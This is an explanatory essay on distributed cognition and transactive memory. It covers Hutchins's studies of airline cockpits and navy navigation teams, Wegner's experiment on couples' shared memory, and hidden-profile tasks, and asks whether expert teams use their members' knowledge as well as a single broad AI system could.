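# Distributed cognition and transactive memory: whether teams already think as one mind

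## What it means to call a team a mind

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and artifacts can remember, compute and decide, and that researchers should then study the system as a whole. A transactive memory system is the knowledge divided among a group's members, together with their awareness of who knows what. Since the 1980s, psychologists, anthropologists and organizational researchers have used these ideas to describe airline crews, ships' navigation teams, couples, surgical teams and work groups, often in language borrowed from the study of individual minds. Their work bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence. A single AI system can now have breadth, meaning working knowledge of many specialties, on a scale that no person can match. That looks like a large advantage over one expert, but it may be a much smaller one over a good team of experts.

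Suppose an online service keeps failing. The network engineer sees repeated requests and suspects a congested link. The hardware technician sees a server running hot because of a worn fan, which looks like a routine repair. The software developer sees time-outs and starts hunting for a bug. The worn fan is causing all of these problems, because the hot server answers late, and the late answers produce both the repeated requests and the time-outs. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) opens with a similar failure, with the evidence split among network logs, hardware sensors and software exceptions.

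The three specialists can solve the problem by consulting one another. The technician then has to mention a fan that seems unimportant, and a colleague has to know enough about heat and processor speed to see why it matters. Alternatively, one engineer or machine that knows all three fields can read all three sets of records. The specialists then don't need to tell each other anything, but the reader must still notice that the observations belong together. Both approaches require integration, which means applying separately held pieces of knowledge to one problem.

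### Cognitive systems

Cognitive science explains thinking in terms of representations, which are states or marks that stand for something else, such as a remembered telephone number, a pencilled sum or the position of a needle on a dial. A cognitive system creates, stores and transforms representations and uses them to guide what it does. Researchers study such a system by asking how it represents information and how the representations change, combine and move through it. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) takes these questions from the psychology of individuals and applies them, "with little modification", to a larger unit, the cockpit of an airliner.

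The definition does not require the representations to be inside one person's head. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper keeps most of the intermediate results on the page. If a second person does the writing while the first calls out the digits, the steps and the answer stay the same. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) state the general principle that a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together. A process inside a brain is therefore not automatically cognitive, and one that runs between several brains can be. Hutchins points out that this wider boundary also has a practical benefit. A psychologist has to infer what goes on inside a head, but anyone in the cockpit can watch much of what passes between two pilots and their instruments.

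Hollan and colleagues treat social organization as a kind of cognitive architecture, because who reports to whom and who sits within earshot of whom largely determine how information flows through a group. They also cite Marvin Minsky, who described each brain as a large society of partially specialized agencies, and conclude that an individual's thinking is distributed too. If they are right, a team and a mind are both assemblies of specialized parts, and the interesting differences between them are in how those parts are connected. The parts of a brain exchange signals continuously and automatically, while colleagues talk to each other only when they think to.

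### The literal claim and the functional claim

People who say a good team thinks as one mind may mean either of two things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other.

The literal claim is that some teams have minds. According to *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, this would mean that the group itself has representational and goal-directed states, and that its cognitive capacities belong to the group rather than to its members. The paper denies that any existing form of distributed problem solving gives a reason to believe this. Its main target is *Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010), which sets aside the search for a general mark of the cognitive and looks at particular capacities. Theiner and colleagues argue that studies of group memory and group problem solving reveal capacities that people commonly ascribe to individuals and can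 aptly ascribe to groups as well. Which side is right depends on philosophical tests for what counts as a mind.

The functional claim is that a good team uses its members' knowledge about as well as one mind holding all of it would. This claim concerns only performance, so it doesn't depend on whether the team actually has a mind. Three engineers with no collective mental life might trace a fault to a worn fan in five minutes, while a committee that met every philosopher's test for having a mind might still remember and reason poorly.

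Hutchins argues that systems larger than a person can have cognitive properties that can't be reduced to those of the people in them. Such a system can still waste most of what its members know, though it is easy to confuse having these properties with using members' knowledge well.

The comparison with AI depends on the functional claim. A hospital choosing between a panel of specialists and a broad AI system wants to know whether the relevant facts will reach the decision. Knowing whether the panel has beliefs of its own would not change the number of correct diagnoses. If the functional claim holds, a single broad system saves time and money but reaches few conclusions that a good team would have missed. If teams regularly fail to use what their members know, a system that holds the same knowledge in one place could find answers the team already had the knowledge to reach.

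### The full-information baseline

To test the functional claim, we can compare a team's score with a full-information baseline, which is the score of a single reasoner who knows everything the team's members know between them. If the n members hold the sets of facts I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ, this reasoner holds the union of those sets. The team's loss is the baseline minus the score the team achieves by talking. If the functional claim is right, the loss should be close to zero.

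Li and colleagues give an example that uses a hidden profile, a decision task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one emerges only when members pool facts that only one of them holds. Four participants must choose whether to evacuate people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks worst on the facts they share, because it has only a school without much privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though a driveway also leads there.

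Each participant also holds one fact that nobody else has. One knows that the river is almost as high as the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking that truck. No single fact rules out a destination, but the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

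Across three tasks of this type, human participants chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before discussion and 38.5 percent after it. People who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60.4 percent of the time, so discussion closed a little over half of the gap. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which also found that groups were significantly less likely to find the right answer when its supporting facts were divided among members than when every member had them all.

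Four in ten answers in the fully informed baseline were still wrong in these tasks, and a team should not be blamed for errors that a well-informed individual would also make. Several people who check one another's reasoning might also beat a lone reasoner with the same facts, so the baseline is not strictly a ceiling, although Li and colleagues treat it as one. The comparison also leaves out labour. A team of forty can build or search far more in a week than one person can, however well informed that person is.

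The largest difficulty is expertise. When the information is eleven short statements about a flood, anyone can read them all, so experimenters can measure the single-reasoner baseline directly. But nobody can absorb the training of a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a radiologist for an experiment, so for teams of real specialists the baseline was long a thought experiment. Broad AI systems are the first plausible candidates to serve as the single reasoner.

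### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most widely used account of how a system could outdo human thinking in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and he distinguishes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions of them. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

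According to a summary from the Lifeboat Foundation, Bostrom counts firms, work teams, academic communities and even humankind as a whole as collective intelligences, but he sets the bar for superintelligence far above anything these groups now achieve. They are best at work that people can divide and do in parallel. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives as examples designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. The same article denies that corporations have speed superintelligence, however many people they employ.

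According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, a collective improves either by gaining members or by organizing them better. In Bostrom's account, as better organization integrates the members more closely, a collective of loosely interacting minds may at some point become one unified intellect. A collective superintelligence could in this way become a quality superintelligence. On this view, "team" and "mind" are two ends of a scale, and the functional claim can be read as a claim about how far along it good human teams already are.

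Breadth does not fit neatly into any of the three forms of superintelligence. A system that knows forty specialties need not think faster than a person, and each piece of its knowledge may be ordinary to somebody. It has the broad knowledge characteristic of a collective, but can use it without the conversation a collective needs. The guide suggests that a single system of comparable speed can do at least as well as a collective at anything the collective can do. It considers the counterexample that groups often think more productively than one person because their members have diverse knowledge and approaches. It does not treat this as an advantage of collectives as such, because a single system could also vary its approach from one moment to the next. Breadth would begin to count as quality superintelligence if holding many fields together produced ideas that no consultation between specialists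 would reach.

What it means for a machine to outperform a group depends on the group. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of general AI, notes that Bostrom compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity" as well as with single people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a similarly high bar by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report sets the bar this high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins, since one AI system may itself consist of millions of running copies. But it also specifies that the human experts are well coordinated. Real groups often are not, so a machine could outperform existing groups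 while falling well short of this idealized one.

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that bear on breadth, including the ability to memorize large parts of the internet. Identical copies can also share what they learn at high bandwidth, while people have to compress it into words. They also cite a counterargument from N. Lawrence that because people can communicate so little of what they think, they have to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine with a wider channel may never need to acquire that ability. If Lawrence is right, slow communication between specialists also has a benefit, because it makes them learn to model one another.

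### The group mind, abandoned and revived

The idea that groups think is much older than the computer. *Group Mind*, a survey of the concept, traces one strand to nineteenth-century writing on the madness of crowds. The best-known work of that kind, Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd* (1895), described people in a crowd as losing their separate judgement to a collective mind. In *The Group Mind* (1920), McDougall wrote about more orderly groups, above all the nation, and argued that psychologists could not understand mental life by studying isolated individuals.

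Psychologists soon turned against the phrase "group mind." Floyd Allport maintained in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1924) that a psychology of groups is wholly a psychology of individuals. Experimenters had good reason to agree, because nobody could say what observation would show whether a group mind was present. *Varieties of Group Cognition* says the early writers were right that what groups do goes beyond the sum of separate contributions. But it says their taste for vitalist metaphors led them to suppose that the cause must be something holistic that no study of individuals could reveal.

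The researchers who revived the idea of a group mind dropped that supposition and looked for ordinary mechanisms. Wegner (1987) kept the old phrase in the subtitle of *Transactive Memory*, "A Contemporary Analysis of the Group Mind", but proposed something an experimenter could test, that people who know each other well divide up the work of remembering and keep track of who remembers what. In 1991, Wegner and two co-authors reasoned that if couples already share an unspoken arrangement of this kind, imposing a different one in the laboratory should make their memory worse. Hutchins made the idea testable in another way, by following representations of airspeed from a printed card to a dial to a spoken call, all of which an observer in the cockpit could see or hear.

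## Thinking spread across people and instruments

Airliners have wings shaped for fast flight, but they have to slow down to land. Below a certain speed the wing stalls, abruptly losing the lift it needs, which is very dangerous near the ground. To fly more slowly, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge, in stages. Each stage has a minimum manoeuvring speed, set safely above the stall speed. Fast air strains the slats and flaps, so the crew waits to extend each stage until shortly before the aircraft slows to the minimum for its current one. The crew also needs a landing speed that is low enough for the runway but high enough to climb away if the crew has to abandon the landing.

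These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so a crew needs a new set for each landing. Hutchins follows one set through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

### From the fuel panel to the wing

The pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the pilot not flying talks to air traffic control, operates the other systems and reads the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when neither is very busy, the pilot not flying prepares the speeds. The fuel panel shows a weight of 121,600 pounds. A booklet has one card for every 2,000 pounds, so the pilot turns to the card for 122,000. It lists minimum speeds for six wing settings and landing speeds for two.

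Both pilots then mark four of these speeds on their own airspeed dials by sliding small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim. They set the bugs at 227 knots (nautical miles per hour) for the wing with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees.

| Step | What it represents | Medium | How long it lasts | Check it allows |
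|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weight | 121,600 lb | Digits on the fuel panel | Changes as fuel burns | Either pilot can compare it with the weight on the card |
| Post the card | The speeds for 122,000 lb | Print, in view of both pilots | The print lasts for years, the choice of page for one approach | A wrong page shows up against the fuel panel, a few inches above |
| Announce the speeds | The same speeds | Speech | Seconds | The pilot flying reads them back |
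| Set the markers | 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots | Positions on the rims of two dials | Until someone moves them | Each pilot can compare both dials with the card |
| Extend slats and flaps | The wing setting that suits the present speed | A needle near a marker, then a spoken call, then a handle position | The call lasts seconds, the handle stays put | The pilot not flying checks the speed before moving the handle |
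| Run the final checklist | Agreement between the dials and the card | Spoken question and answers | Seconds | Each pilot looks again at both dials and the card |
| Call out deviations | The gap between actual and target speed | A needle against an orange marker, then speech | Moments | The pilot flying hears of an error without looking at the dial |

The crew reads safe speeds from cards, using calculations done when the manufacturer drew up the tables. Each card lists a weight together with its speeds, so a pilot who picks the right weight necessarily gets the right speeds. The open card also records which weight the crew settled on, so either pilot can check it ten minutes later without asking.

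Speech lasts only seconds, so someone has to attend to it at once, but it uses hearing, which is less busy than sight during an approach. A speed marker stays in place through interruptions, so the crew can work out the speeds in a quiet period and use them ten to fifteen minutes later, when they have far more to do.

As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting and the pilot not flying moves the handle. Hutchins thinks airlines probably divided the job this way to keep the flying pilot's hands on the controls, since the nose tends to pitch as the flaps move. The division also means a second person looks at the speed before the flaps move.

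On the final approach, both pilots use a fifth marker, which is orange, sits inside the dial and shows the target speed. At 500 feet above the airfield, the pilot not flying might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the aircraft is four knots fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. Once the final flaps are set, the same pilot also calls out any deviation of more than five knots. The pilot can check this without subtracting, because the base of the orange marker covers about ten knots of the scale, and the speed is within five knots of the target if the needle points at any part of it. The designers never planned this use. An engineer who specified a similar dial for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the marker has this width so that it never hides more than one large tick mark.

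### Judging position instead of remembering numbers

Hutchins thinks that speed markers, which people usually describe as memory aids, improve the cockpit's memory and not the pilot's. Without markers, a pilot has to remember that the next limit is 152 knots, read the needle's value from the scale and compare the two numbers. With markers, the pilot checks whether the needle is close to one of them, so the task no longer depends on memory for numbers. The pilot must still remember which flap setting each marker stands for. Both pilots may well learn the speeds by handling them so often, but the landing does not rely on that. Hutchins argues that the cockpit remembers the speeds in the sense that the cockpit as a whole keeps them available. A critic can accept this account of the procedure and still call the dial a tool and not part of any mind.

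The move from round dials to airspeed tapes in many newer cockpits partly tested this analysis. A tape is a moving strip of numbers that shows only the part of the scale around the current speed. If pilots needed only the current speed, a tape should have served them as well as a dial. According to Hollan and colleagues, pilots rarely think of their speed as a number, and the tapes removed the features of the dial that they used. A pilot can see from the corner of an eye that the needle on a dial sits in a different place when the aircraft is fast, whereas a tape looks much the same at any speed.

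In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report for NASA, Hutchins notes that many pilots felt uncomfortable with the tapes but struggled to explain why. He also mentions at least one fatal accident linked to a loss of speed awareness with a digital tape. Boeing later put a digital copy of the old dial into a new cockpit. This evidence fits the analysis better than the assumption that the dial merely shows a number, though complaints and an accident are not a controlled comparison.

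The same report describes a newer display that spares pilots a calculation. Suppose an aircraft travelling at 400 nautical miles an hour must lose 18,000 feet before a point 40 nautical miles ahead. The pilot of an older airliner divides distance by speed to get six minutes, then divides 18,000 by six to get a descent rate of 3,000 feet per minute. On the moving map in Boeing cockpits, a green arc marks where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude, and the pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the point. No one has to do the division, but the pilot must still compare the arc with the point, because the aircraft's computer has no record that this altitude belongs to that point.

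### Plotting a ship's position

The cockpit procedure depends on two people and a few well-chosen objects. The unit of study in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) is a larger group with more junior members, the navigation team on a US Navy ship. In open water, one person usually does the navigation. Near a port, where a ship has little room to manoeuvre, the work can be too much for one person, and a team takes over. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short description of the team, describes up to ten people spread over four connected areas of the bridge.

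The team repeats one procedure, the fix cycle, for as long as the ship is near land. Observers on either side of the ship aim telescopic sights at landmarks and read off each landmark's bearing, its direction as a three-digit number of degrees. They report the numbers by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. The plotter sets each number on a plotting tool and draws a line through the landmark on the chart. The ship must lie somewhere on each line, so its position is where the lines cross. The plotter then projects the ship's course forward, and the team chooses landmarks for the next round. During the cycle, each landmark's direction becomes digits on a scale, then speech, writing, an angle on a tool and finally a line on the chart.

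The team always takes three bearings. Two would be enough to fix the position, but unless their lines are parallel they will cross somewhere even if one is wrong. Three good bearings form a small triangle on the chart, and a bad one makes the triangle larger. The plotter can see from a large triangle that something is wrong, but cannot tell from the triangle alone which bearing is at fault.

Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, observed teams aboard several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but almost none of the errors reached the team's final output because other members caught and corrected them. To catch an error, they argue, a person needs access to the faulty work, enough knowledge to see that it is wrong and attention to spare. Perspective also matters, because different jobs make different mistakes visible. An observer who treats a bearing as three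 digits to read from a scale may report a direction that a look at the coast would rule out. The plotter is more likely to notice the mistake because plotting requires turning the digits back into a direction.

The career ladder also helps the team catch errors. Novices start by taking bearings and move up to recording and plotting, the same path the data follows, so whoever receives a faulty number has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice whose ship lay due west of its harbour at noon. Asked how far west it could continue and still be back by four, the novice marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that a ship that sailed on to that point could not be back in time. The right method is to take the four hours available, subtract the time needed to return from the present position, and halve the remainder.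 A ship one hour out can sail west for another hour and a half and then take two and a half hours to return.

Members also do parts of one another's jobs. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, reports that the real division of labour on the bridge looked very little like the nominal one. It attributes the team's robustness to the large overlap in members' knowledge and their ability to see one another work. The drawback is that several people have to learn the same things, and a person who watches a colleague's work has less attention for their own.

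### A new division of labour

The best-known episode in the book is a breakdown. As the ship was entering a harbour, an engineering failure put its gyrocompass out of action. The gyrocompass had given the team directions measured from true north, ready to plot. Without it they had to calculate each one from a magnetic compass, which required the sequence that Hutchins writes as

C + D = M, M + V = T, T + RB = TB.

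The compass heading C plus the deviation D, which corrects for the ship's own magnetism, gives the magnetic heading M. Adding the variation V, the local difference between magnetic and true north, gives the true heading T. Adding the relative bearing RB, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark, gives the true bearing TB, which the plotter needs. If the compass reads 40 degrees, the deviation is 2, the variation is 14 and the landmark lies 100 degrees off the bow, the true bearing is 156 degrees.

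This takes three additions for each landmark, or nine for a three-line fix. The first two additions give the ship's true heading, which is the same for every landmark sighted at the same moment. A team that works out the heading once needs five additions instead of nine, and it can assign the heading to one person and the relative bearings to another.

The sailors on the bridge tried various arrangements while the ship kept moving, without reasoning out a solution beforehand. At first they did their sums in whatever order the numbers became available. In time they settled into a stable arrangement in which the parts of the calculation fitted the division of work. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, accepts that some of this came from conscious reflection, but argues that the new division of labour arose as each person adapted to the demands of their own part. He writes that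 the organization discovered the solution "before it was discovered by any of the participants".

This is the strongest example in his work of a group reaching a result that none of its members had in mind. But it is a single incident, and nobody could rerun it with a crew that stopped to plan, so it does not show that this kind of adaptation is fast or reliable. The sailors' achievement was also fairly specific. They already had the rules for correcting a compass and found a way to divide the arithmetic among themselves.

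### What the observations establish

Hutchins observed over 100 flights from airline cockpits, held a commercial pilot's certificate and studied recordings of crews in simulators. On those flights he never saw a crew fail to compute and set its approach speeds. This is good evidence that crews follow the procedure, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably. With no failures in 100 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, by the usual 95 percent standard, and crews may take more care when a researcher is sitting behind them. Hutchins adds that crews occasionally miss these items, sometimes with results that make headlines.

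Hutchins also calls his cockpit account "somewhat stylized". He assembled it from manuals and many observations rather than transcribing a particular landing. It gives no figures for how often pilots misread a card, how often a cross-check catches the mistake or how crews perform with a different arrangement. The ship studies have a similar gap. Seifert and Hutchins list trade-offs in designing such teams, such as whether a qualified navigator should help with the calculations or only watch for errors, and say they know of no way to quantify them.

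The sociologist Graham Button raised a different objection in a *Book Review* (1997) of *Cognition in the Wild*. He admired the book's description of navigation but thought a reader could remove the talk of computation and cognitive systems without weakening it. His objection is fair for much of the fix cycle, which makes sense in ordinary terms, but less convincing for the airspeed tapes. There, asking how pilots use the position of a needle led to the specific diagnosis that visual cues were missing, and to the remedy of restoring them.

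Testing such diagnoses requires measurements. *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* describes an autopilot interface designed on these principles. Hutchins's team compared it with the Boeing 747-400's interface in a NASA simulator, but the paper gives no results. To guard against altitude mistakes, a major airline began in the late 1980s to require one pilot to set the target altitude, announce it and point to the display until the other read it aloud. Hutchins calculates that this gives a crew eight opportunities to catch an error instead of four, but this does not measure how many more errors crews caught.

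Counts of caught errors would be hard to interpret. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She argues that detected errors depend on how willing staff are to report them as well as on how many they make. A team that cross-checks well could therefore have a higher recorded error rate than a team that misses its mistakes. A fair test of these systems would have to measure the errors that reach the patient or the runway.

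### How these systems fail

A common mistake is to swap two digits, such as reading 132 as 123. The crew has a good chance of catching this because the other pilot can see the same card and has a separate dial to compare.

A wrong card is harder to catch. Safe speeds rise roughly with the square root of weight, so a pilot who opened the booklet at 112,000 pounds instead of 122,000 would get a landing speed about five knots too low and a first marker nearly ten knots too low. The pilots would read the numbers back correctly, both dials would match the card, and the final checklist would show no disagreement. Only comparing the card with the fuel panel would reveal the mistake, and even that would miss it if the weight on the panel were wrong. *Collective Failure*, a chapter on errors in teams, distinguishes errors that begin with one member from errors that begin with the group, because the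 two spread differently. A wrong card begins as one pilot's slip, but once it is posted, both pilots rely on it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that one check misses an error, k the number of checks, and c the share of errors that lie in a source all the checks rely on. The chance that an error gets through is then

c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

If each check is independent and misses one error in ten, four checks let through one error in 10,000 and eight let through one in 100 million. But if one error in a hundred comes from a source that all the checks rely on, about one in a hundred gets through whether the crew makes four checks or eight. Beyond a certain point, consulting a second source of information catches more errors than checking the first one again.

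People can also make one another's checks less independent. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving bearing observers a better sense of direction so that they notice implausible readings, but warn that an observer who expects a certain number may be more inclined to see it. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins also simulated communicating groups on a computer and found that more communication was not always better. If colleagues exchange opinions before each has looked at the evidence, they may all adopt the same mistake, and their agreement then adds little evidence that they are right.

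Checks also fail when people can't see one another's work or have no time to look. Hutchins cites captains who complained that they could barely see what the first officer was typing into the flight computer, because each pilot had a separate keypad and screen. People stressed by a heavy workload make more errors and have less attention for catching one another's.

Correcting a teammate's errors can also slow that person's learning. Hokkaido University's *Team success can hide individual mistakes* (2026) reports an experiment on a joint movement task in which one participant acted as the passer. Passers corrected their own errors more, and learned more, when the team failed. On a ship, a junior observer whose bad bearings never affect the final position may therefore have less reason to improve, unless the person who catches the error explains it.

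These arrangements work best for tasks that recur often. An airline's planes land thousands of times, so it is worth working out the speeds in advance, printing them and training every pilot in the same checks. Hollan and colleagues similarly describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to frequent problems, though it can also blind people to other ways of doing things. In the cockpit, the designers decided long before the flight that weight and wing setting belong together, and they put both on the card. The pilots therefore have very little left to integrate, and a single expert who knew everything about the aircraft would arrive at the same speeds.

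A team has much less help with a new problem. When the gyrocompass failed, the sailors still had the rules for correcting a magnetic compass, but they had to search for a workable arrangement while the ship was under way. The engineers with the failing online service are worse off, because nobody has told them that a server's temperature and the timing of its replies are part of the same problem. They have to discover that by talking to one another, which is easier if each of them knows what the others know.

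## Transactive memory: knowing who knows what

The network engineer from the failing online service doesn't have to learn how heat slows a processor, as long as the engineer knows that the hardware technician understands heat and asks. Psychologists use the term "directory" for one member's record of which topics the others know about. Directories are central to the theory of transactive memory, which Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel set out in 1985 to explain how couples remember. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of a blackout in which one partner may not know where the candles are, but can still find them by asking the other.

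### Updating, allocation and retrieval

Wegner and his co-authors compare people to a network of computers with separate memories, each of which keeps a short record of what the others contain. Some computers share a single memory that all of them can read, but people can't do this. Wegner (1995) named three processes that a network with separate memories needs, whether its members are machines or people. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means giving a new item to the member who should remember it. Retrieval coordination means planning how to find the item again, starting with who is likely to have it.

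Suppose three people run a small museum. Ana looks after the building, Ben the loans from other museums and Carla the money. A letter arrives about the insurance on a borrowed painting, and Ana passes it to Ben without studying it, which is allocation. Months later Carla needs the insured value and goes straight to Ben, which is retrieval coordination. Ben tells her that a new assistant now handles insurance, and she remembers this for next time, which is directory updating. The arrangement saves everyone effort, but it typically fails when each person thinks someone else is responsible for the information. If Ben had thought insurance was Carla's business, neither of them would have kept the letter.

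Researchers often define transactive memory as a shared understanding of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, think this definition leaves out too much. Members must also know different things, because even a perfect directory is useless if everyone knows the same things. They must also use the directory, and using it changes it, because each question teaches the person who asks it something about who knows what, and people who regularly answer questions on a topic tend to learn more about it.

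Lewis and Herndon also note that the 1985 theory included "integrations", new knowledge that members create when they discover links between what they separately know. Tracing the time-outs to a worn fan would be an example.

### How people learn who knows what

People begin with stereotypes, guessing from a stranger's age and sex what that person is likely to know. Wegner and colleagues asked couples to say, for each of seven topics, which partner knew more. The two partners agreed on 5.52 topics on average. Other people compared themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, and the researchers then matched each person's answers with a stranger's. These pairs agreed on 4.04 topics. Chance alone would give 3.5, so stereotypes were only slightly better than chance, and most of what the couples knew about each other came from other sources.

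Partners learn who knows what partly through agreement. The one who offers to pay the bills becomes the one who knows about them. They also learn through self-disclosure, since a person who mentions loving the zoo probably knows something about animals. And they notice who has access to information. If one partner took the call about Saturday's party, talked about it longest or spoke to the host most recently, the other will assume that partner knows the details. Wegner and colleagues note that scientists do much the same when they cite whoever discovered something first, studied it longest or wrote about it last.

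All of these are indirect signs of knowledge, and they can mislead. Acting on them can also create the knowledge they suggest. Lewis and Herndon describe an experiment by Hollingshead and Fraidin (2003) in which people used gender stereotypes to guess what their partners knew, and the guesses then affected who took responsibility for which topics. If everyone expects a man to know about cars, they will ask him about cars, which gives him a reason to learn the answers.

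People also divide the work of remembering more sharply when they are rewarded for it. In *Cognitive Interdependence and Convergent Expectations in Transactive Memory*, Hollingshead (2001) varied what participants believed about a partner's expertise and whether they earned more by recalling the same information as the partner or different information. They divided the material most when they thought their expertise differed and they were rewarded for remembering different things. Their memories overlapped most when they thought their expertise was similar and they were rewarded for remembering the same things. In workplaces, according to Lewis and Herndon, transactive memory develops better in groups whose members know each other and communicate often, and worse in teams divided by location into strong subgroups.

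### What a directory is worth

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of what a directory can add. Suppose five people can each remember 1,000 items, and each gives up 50 of them to make room for a directory. That leaves 950 items of their own. If no two people remember the same thing, the other four hold 3,800 between them. To obtain one of those, a member has to name the right colleague, get an answer and understand it. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a request succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the time. One member can then expect to reach

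950 + 0.729 × 3,800 ≈ 3,720 items.

A person working alone would have 1,000 items, so giving up 50 provides access to about 2,770 others. One person who knew everything the five know would have 4,750 and would not have to ask anybody.

Directories become outdated as people change jobs, learn new things and forget old ones. If the chance of naming the right colleague falls from 90 to 60 percent, the member can reach only about 2,800 items. At 25 percent, which is no better than picking one of the four at random, the member can reach about 1,720. People who never made a directory would do slightly better, because they would keep all 1,000 of their own items and could reach about 1,810 by asking a random colleague.

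The group can lose access to knowledge even when the total amount it holds stays the same. Suppose one of the five leaves, and the replacement knows just as much about a different subject. The group still holds 4,750 items, but until the others update their directories, each of them can reach only about 3,030.

In a group of five, a member who doesn't know which colleague has the answer can ask all four in turn, but nobody can do that in a company of 5,000. *The contingent effects of transactive memory*, which describes a computer simulation of group memory, also finds that the benefit of knowing who knows what depends on group size. This knowledge improved decision quality more in small groups and speed more in large groups.

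The figure of 3,720 applies to problems that need one item at a time. If a problem needs a fact from each of three colleagues, and each request has a 0.729 chance of success, all three requests succeed only 39 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the member knows what to ask for, but the engineers with the failing service did not know.

### Couples against strangers

A 1991 experiment by Wegner and colleagues tested whether couples have a transactive memory system. The researchers recruited 59 dating couples on a Texas university campus, whose partners had known each other for an average of 28.7 months. They randomly assigned people to do a memory task either with their own partner or with an opposite-sex stranger from another couple.

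Each pair studied 64 sentences printed on cards, four to a card, with 30 seconds for each card. Every sentence contained an underlined word or phrase from one of seven categories: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. One sentence in the alcohol category said that Midori is a melon liqueur. The experimenter asked the pairs to remember the underlined items together and told them they would take a joint test later.

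The experimenter also assigned topics to some pairs, telling them to assume, just for that day, that one partner was the expert in certain categories and the other in the rest. Labels on the table reminded them who had which categories. To keep the assignments realistic, the researchers copied the divisions of expertise that earlier participants had reported.

The pairs could not talk while they studied. They then spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle before the experimenter separated them. Each person wrote down every item they could remember, and an item counted towards the pair's score if either of them recalled it.

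| Items recalled | No assigned topics | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| Couples, per pair | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers, per pair | 27.64 | 30.14 |
| Couples, per person | 18.90 | 13.66 |
| Strangers, per person | 16.31 | 18.21 |

Without assigned topics, couples recalled nearly four more items than strangers. The theory predicts this advantage, but the evidence for it is weak because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The harm from assigning topics is much clearer, as couples who were assigned them recalled 7.65 fewer items than couples who were not. The researchers expected this result if couples already had an unspoken arrangement.

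With assigned topics, strangers came within 1.3 items of the couples' best score. A brief instruction may have helped strangers almost as much as two years together had helped couples. But the strangers' improvement was not statistically significant, and the paper also gives a second pair of averages for them, 25.43 and 30.78, with no explanation of the discrepancy. On either set of figures, the strangers with assigned topics did nearly as well as the best couples, but the experiment can't establish that the instruction was the reason.

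It is also unclear that the couples succeeded by dividing the work. Across all the pairs, an average of 5.28 items were recalled by both people and 22.88 by only one. Two people who each recalled about 17 of the 64 items at random would have only about 4.4 in common, so the overlap was, if anything, larger than chance would produce. Some items are easier to remember than others, which would increase the overlap, but these totals are not evidence that partners left each other's topics alone. When topics were assigned, each partner in a couple remembered less, but the two did not duplicate more of each other's work.

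Wegner and colleagues found that people working with their own partner did significantly worse than those working with a stranger only on topics that they already considered their own and that the experimenter had also assigned to them. They recalled 17 percent of these items, against 28 percent for people working with strangers. They did not do significantly worse on topics where the experimenter's plan conflicted with the couple's own. The researchers compare the effect to a tennis stroke that falters once the player starts to analyse it. They had not predicted the result, which rests on only 21 pairs, and they call it preliminary. They found no difference between conditions on the jigsaw puzzle, which makes a general loss of motivation unlikely. Couples who had been close for longer did no better than the others.

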